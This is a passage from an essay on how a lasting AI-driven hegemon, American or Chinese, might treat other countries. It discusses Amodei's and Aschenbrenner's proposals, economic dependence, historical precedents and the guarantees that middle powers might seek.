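
China supplies the best public good on this list, its open-weight models. But Chinese companies have a commercial reason to give models away, since they are behind and want users. American companies charge for theirs because customers will pay for the best. If Chinese companies took the lead, they might start charging too, so their openness today is weak evidence of how a dominant China would behave. Similarly, American chip controls partly reflect the country's current lead in chips.

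### An "eternal 1991"

The best-known hopeful vision of lasting dominance comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a coalition of democracies take the lead in AI, use it to gain military superiority, and share AI's benefits, such as new medicines, with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Rivals would eventually do better by accepting the same bargain than by competing. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

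Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a similar bargain with China. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, quote both men and place such plans within a "dominance doctrine", which assumes that the first state to build superintelligence could keep it under control. They add that the winning state might not remain stable at home.

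Amodei is more worried in his later essays. In January 2025 he wrote that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage", and used this mainly as an argument for denying China chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he still wanted democracies to stay ahead, but warned that they might turn AI on their own citizens. He also named AI companies, including his own, as a possible threat. He wanted an absolute ban on democracies using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. This would protect citizens of the leading democracies, but do much less for people in other countries, who would have no vote in the coalition.

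Critics expect those people to become dependent. In *The Two Empires of AI*, Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, and the software executive Christopher Ahlberg argue that only the United States and China have enough expert researchers, electricity and capital to build advanced AI without anyone's permission. They give the example of DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory based in London. Because Google owns it, American export controls would apply to its work in a crisis. Segal thinks companies could also cut off weaker countries in disputes over taxes or online content.

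How much a hegemon could extract from other countries depends on their alternatives. Suppose access to the best model is worth $100 million a year to a country's hospitals, and a free open-weight model would provide $80 million of that value. The country would pay at most $20 million a year for the best model. If there were no close substitute, the owner could charge almost $100 million. Open models are now only several months behind, which limits what the leader can charge. A leader that pulled years ahead could keep most of the benefit.

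However, dependence does not always lead to exploitation. West Germany, Japan and South Korea relied on American protection for decades and became rich. Being cut off from the leader could be worse than depending on it. Mark Kennedy, who worries about American influence, warns that developing countries might have fewer choices if the United States stayed away and left them to a single rival supplier.

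The 1990s also looked less generous from outside the West. When a financial crisis hit Asia in 1997, Japan proposed a regional fund to lend to the countries affected. The United States opposed it, and South Korea, Thailand and Indonesia had to accept painful conditions from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Afterwards, Asian governments built up large dollar reserves and set up currency swap lines among themselves so that they would not need to borrow from the IMF again. They could do this only because the American lead still left them room to build their own financial defences.

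### Would a hegemon that never declined need consent?

Weaker countries have had three ways to get better terms from a hegemon. They could leave, as France did in 1966 when it withdrew its forces from NATO's joint command. They could lean towards a rival. During the Cold War, according to *Hegemonic stability theory*, the United States let western Europe and Japan keep many trade barriers to keep them on its side. Or they could wait, since a leader's power usually faded within a few generations. Lock-in would remove the third option, and also the second if the hegemon had disarmed its rivals or far outgrown them.

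Lock-in would also weaken the hegemon's own reasons for restraint. The political scientist John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that leaders build fair institutions and accept limits on their power partly so that the rules will still protect them when they are weaker. Keohane's regimes depend on a similar motive. A country helps others without an immediate return because it may need help later, when, in his words, "the tables are turned". A state that knew it would never need help would lose that reason to give it.

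An AI hegemon would still need other countries' cooperation at first. Today's AI leaders depend on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for their chips, and other countries' nuclear weapons would still deter an attack unless AI found a way to stop them. Past empires also needed large numbers of local people. About a thousand senior civil servants could run British India, which had some 300 million people, only because Indians staffed the police, the army and the railways. In his non-cooperation campaigns, Gandhi asked those people to stop. If machines did their jobs, refusing to work would have much less effect.

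Generosity would cost a hegemon less as its share of world output grew. If it produced 90 percent of the world's output and gave away 1 percent of its income, everyone else's income would rise by 9 percent. The United States produces about 26 percent of the world's output today, so the same sacrifice would raise other countries' income by only about a third of 1 percent. The Marshall Plan cost the United States a similar share, a little over 1 percent of its output a year. A lasting hegemon could therefore make the rest of the world much richer at little cost, but it would have less need to do so.

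A lasting AI hegemon might neglect other countries rather than exploit them. If its machines supplied everything it wanted, it would have little reason to exploit foreign workers or to buy from them. The United States was unwilling to lead the world economy in the 1930s, and a self-sufficient hegemon might repeat that on a larger scale.

How a lasting AI hegemon treated foreigners would depend mostly on its domestic politics. If it were the United States, voters, courts and journalists could object to the mistreatment of other countries, as many did during the Vietnam War. But foreigners could not vote, and American voters who saw no benefit in foreign aid could end it. China might interfere less in how other countries choose their governments, since it attaches few political conditions to its loans, and some governments would prefer that. But Chinese citizens could not vote out a leadership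 that abused its power abroad. This difference favours an American hegemon as long as its elections and courts keep working, but AI could help a small group take over a democracy.

Aschenbrenner would make his offer when American victory was already certain and other countries had the least to bargain with. They would do better to ask for guarantees while the leader still needed their factories, minerals, electricity and customers. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes middle powers trying to build AI outside the control of either superpower, which would also give them leverage. Guarantees could outlast their leverage only if the hegemon could not easily undo them. For example, the agreement could give other countries their own copies of open-weight models and enough chips to run them, which a later government in Washington or Beijing could not switch off.
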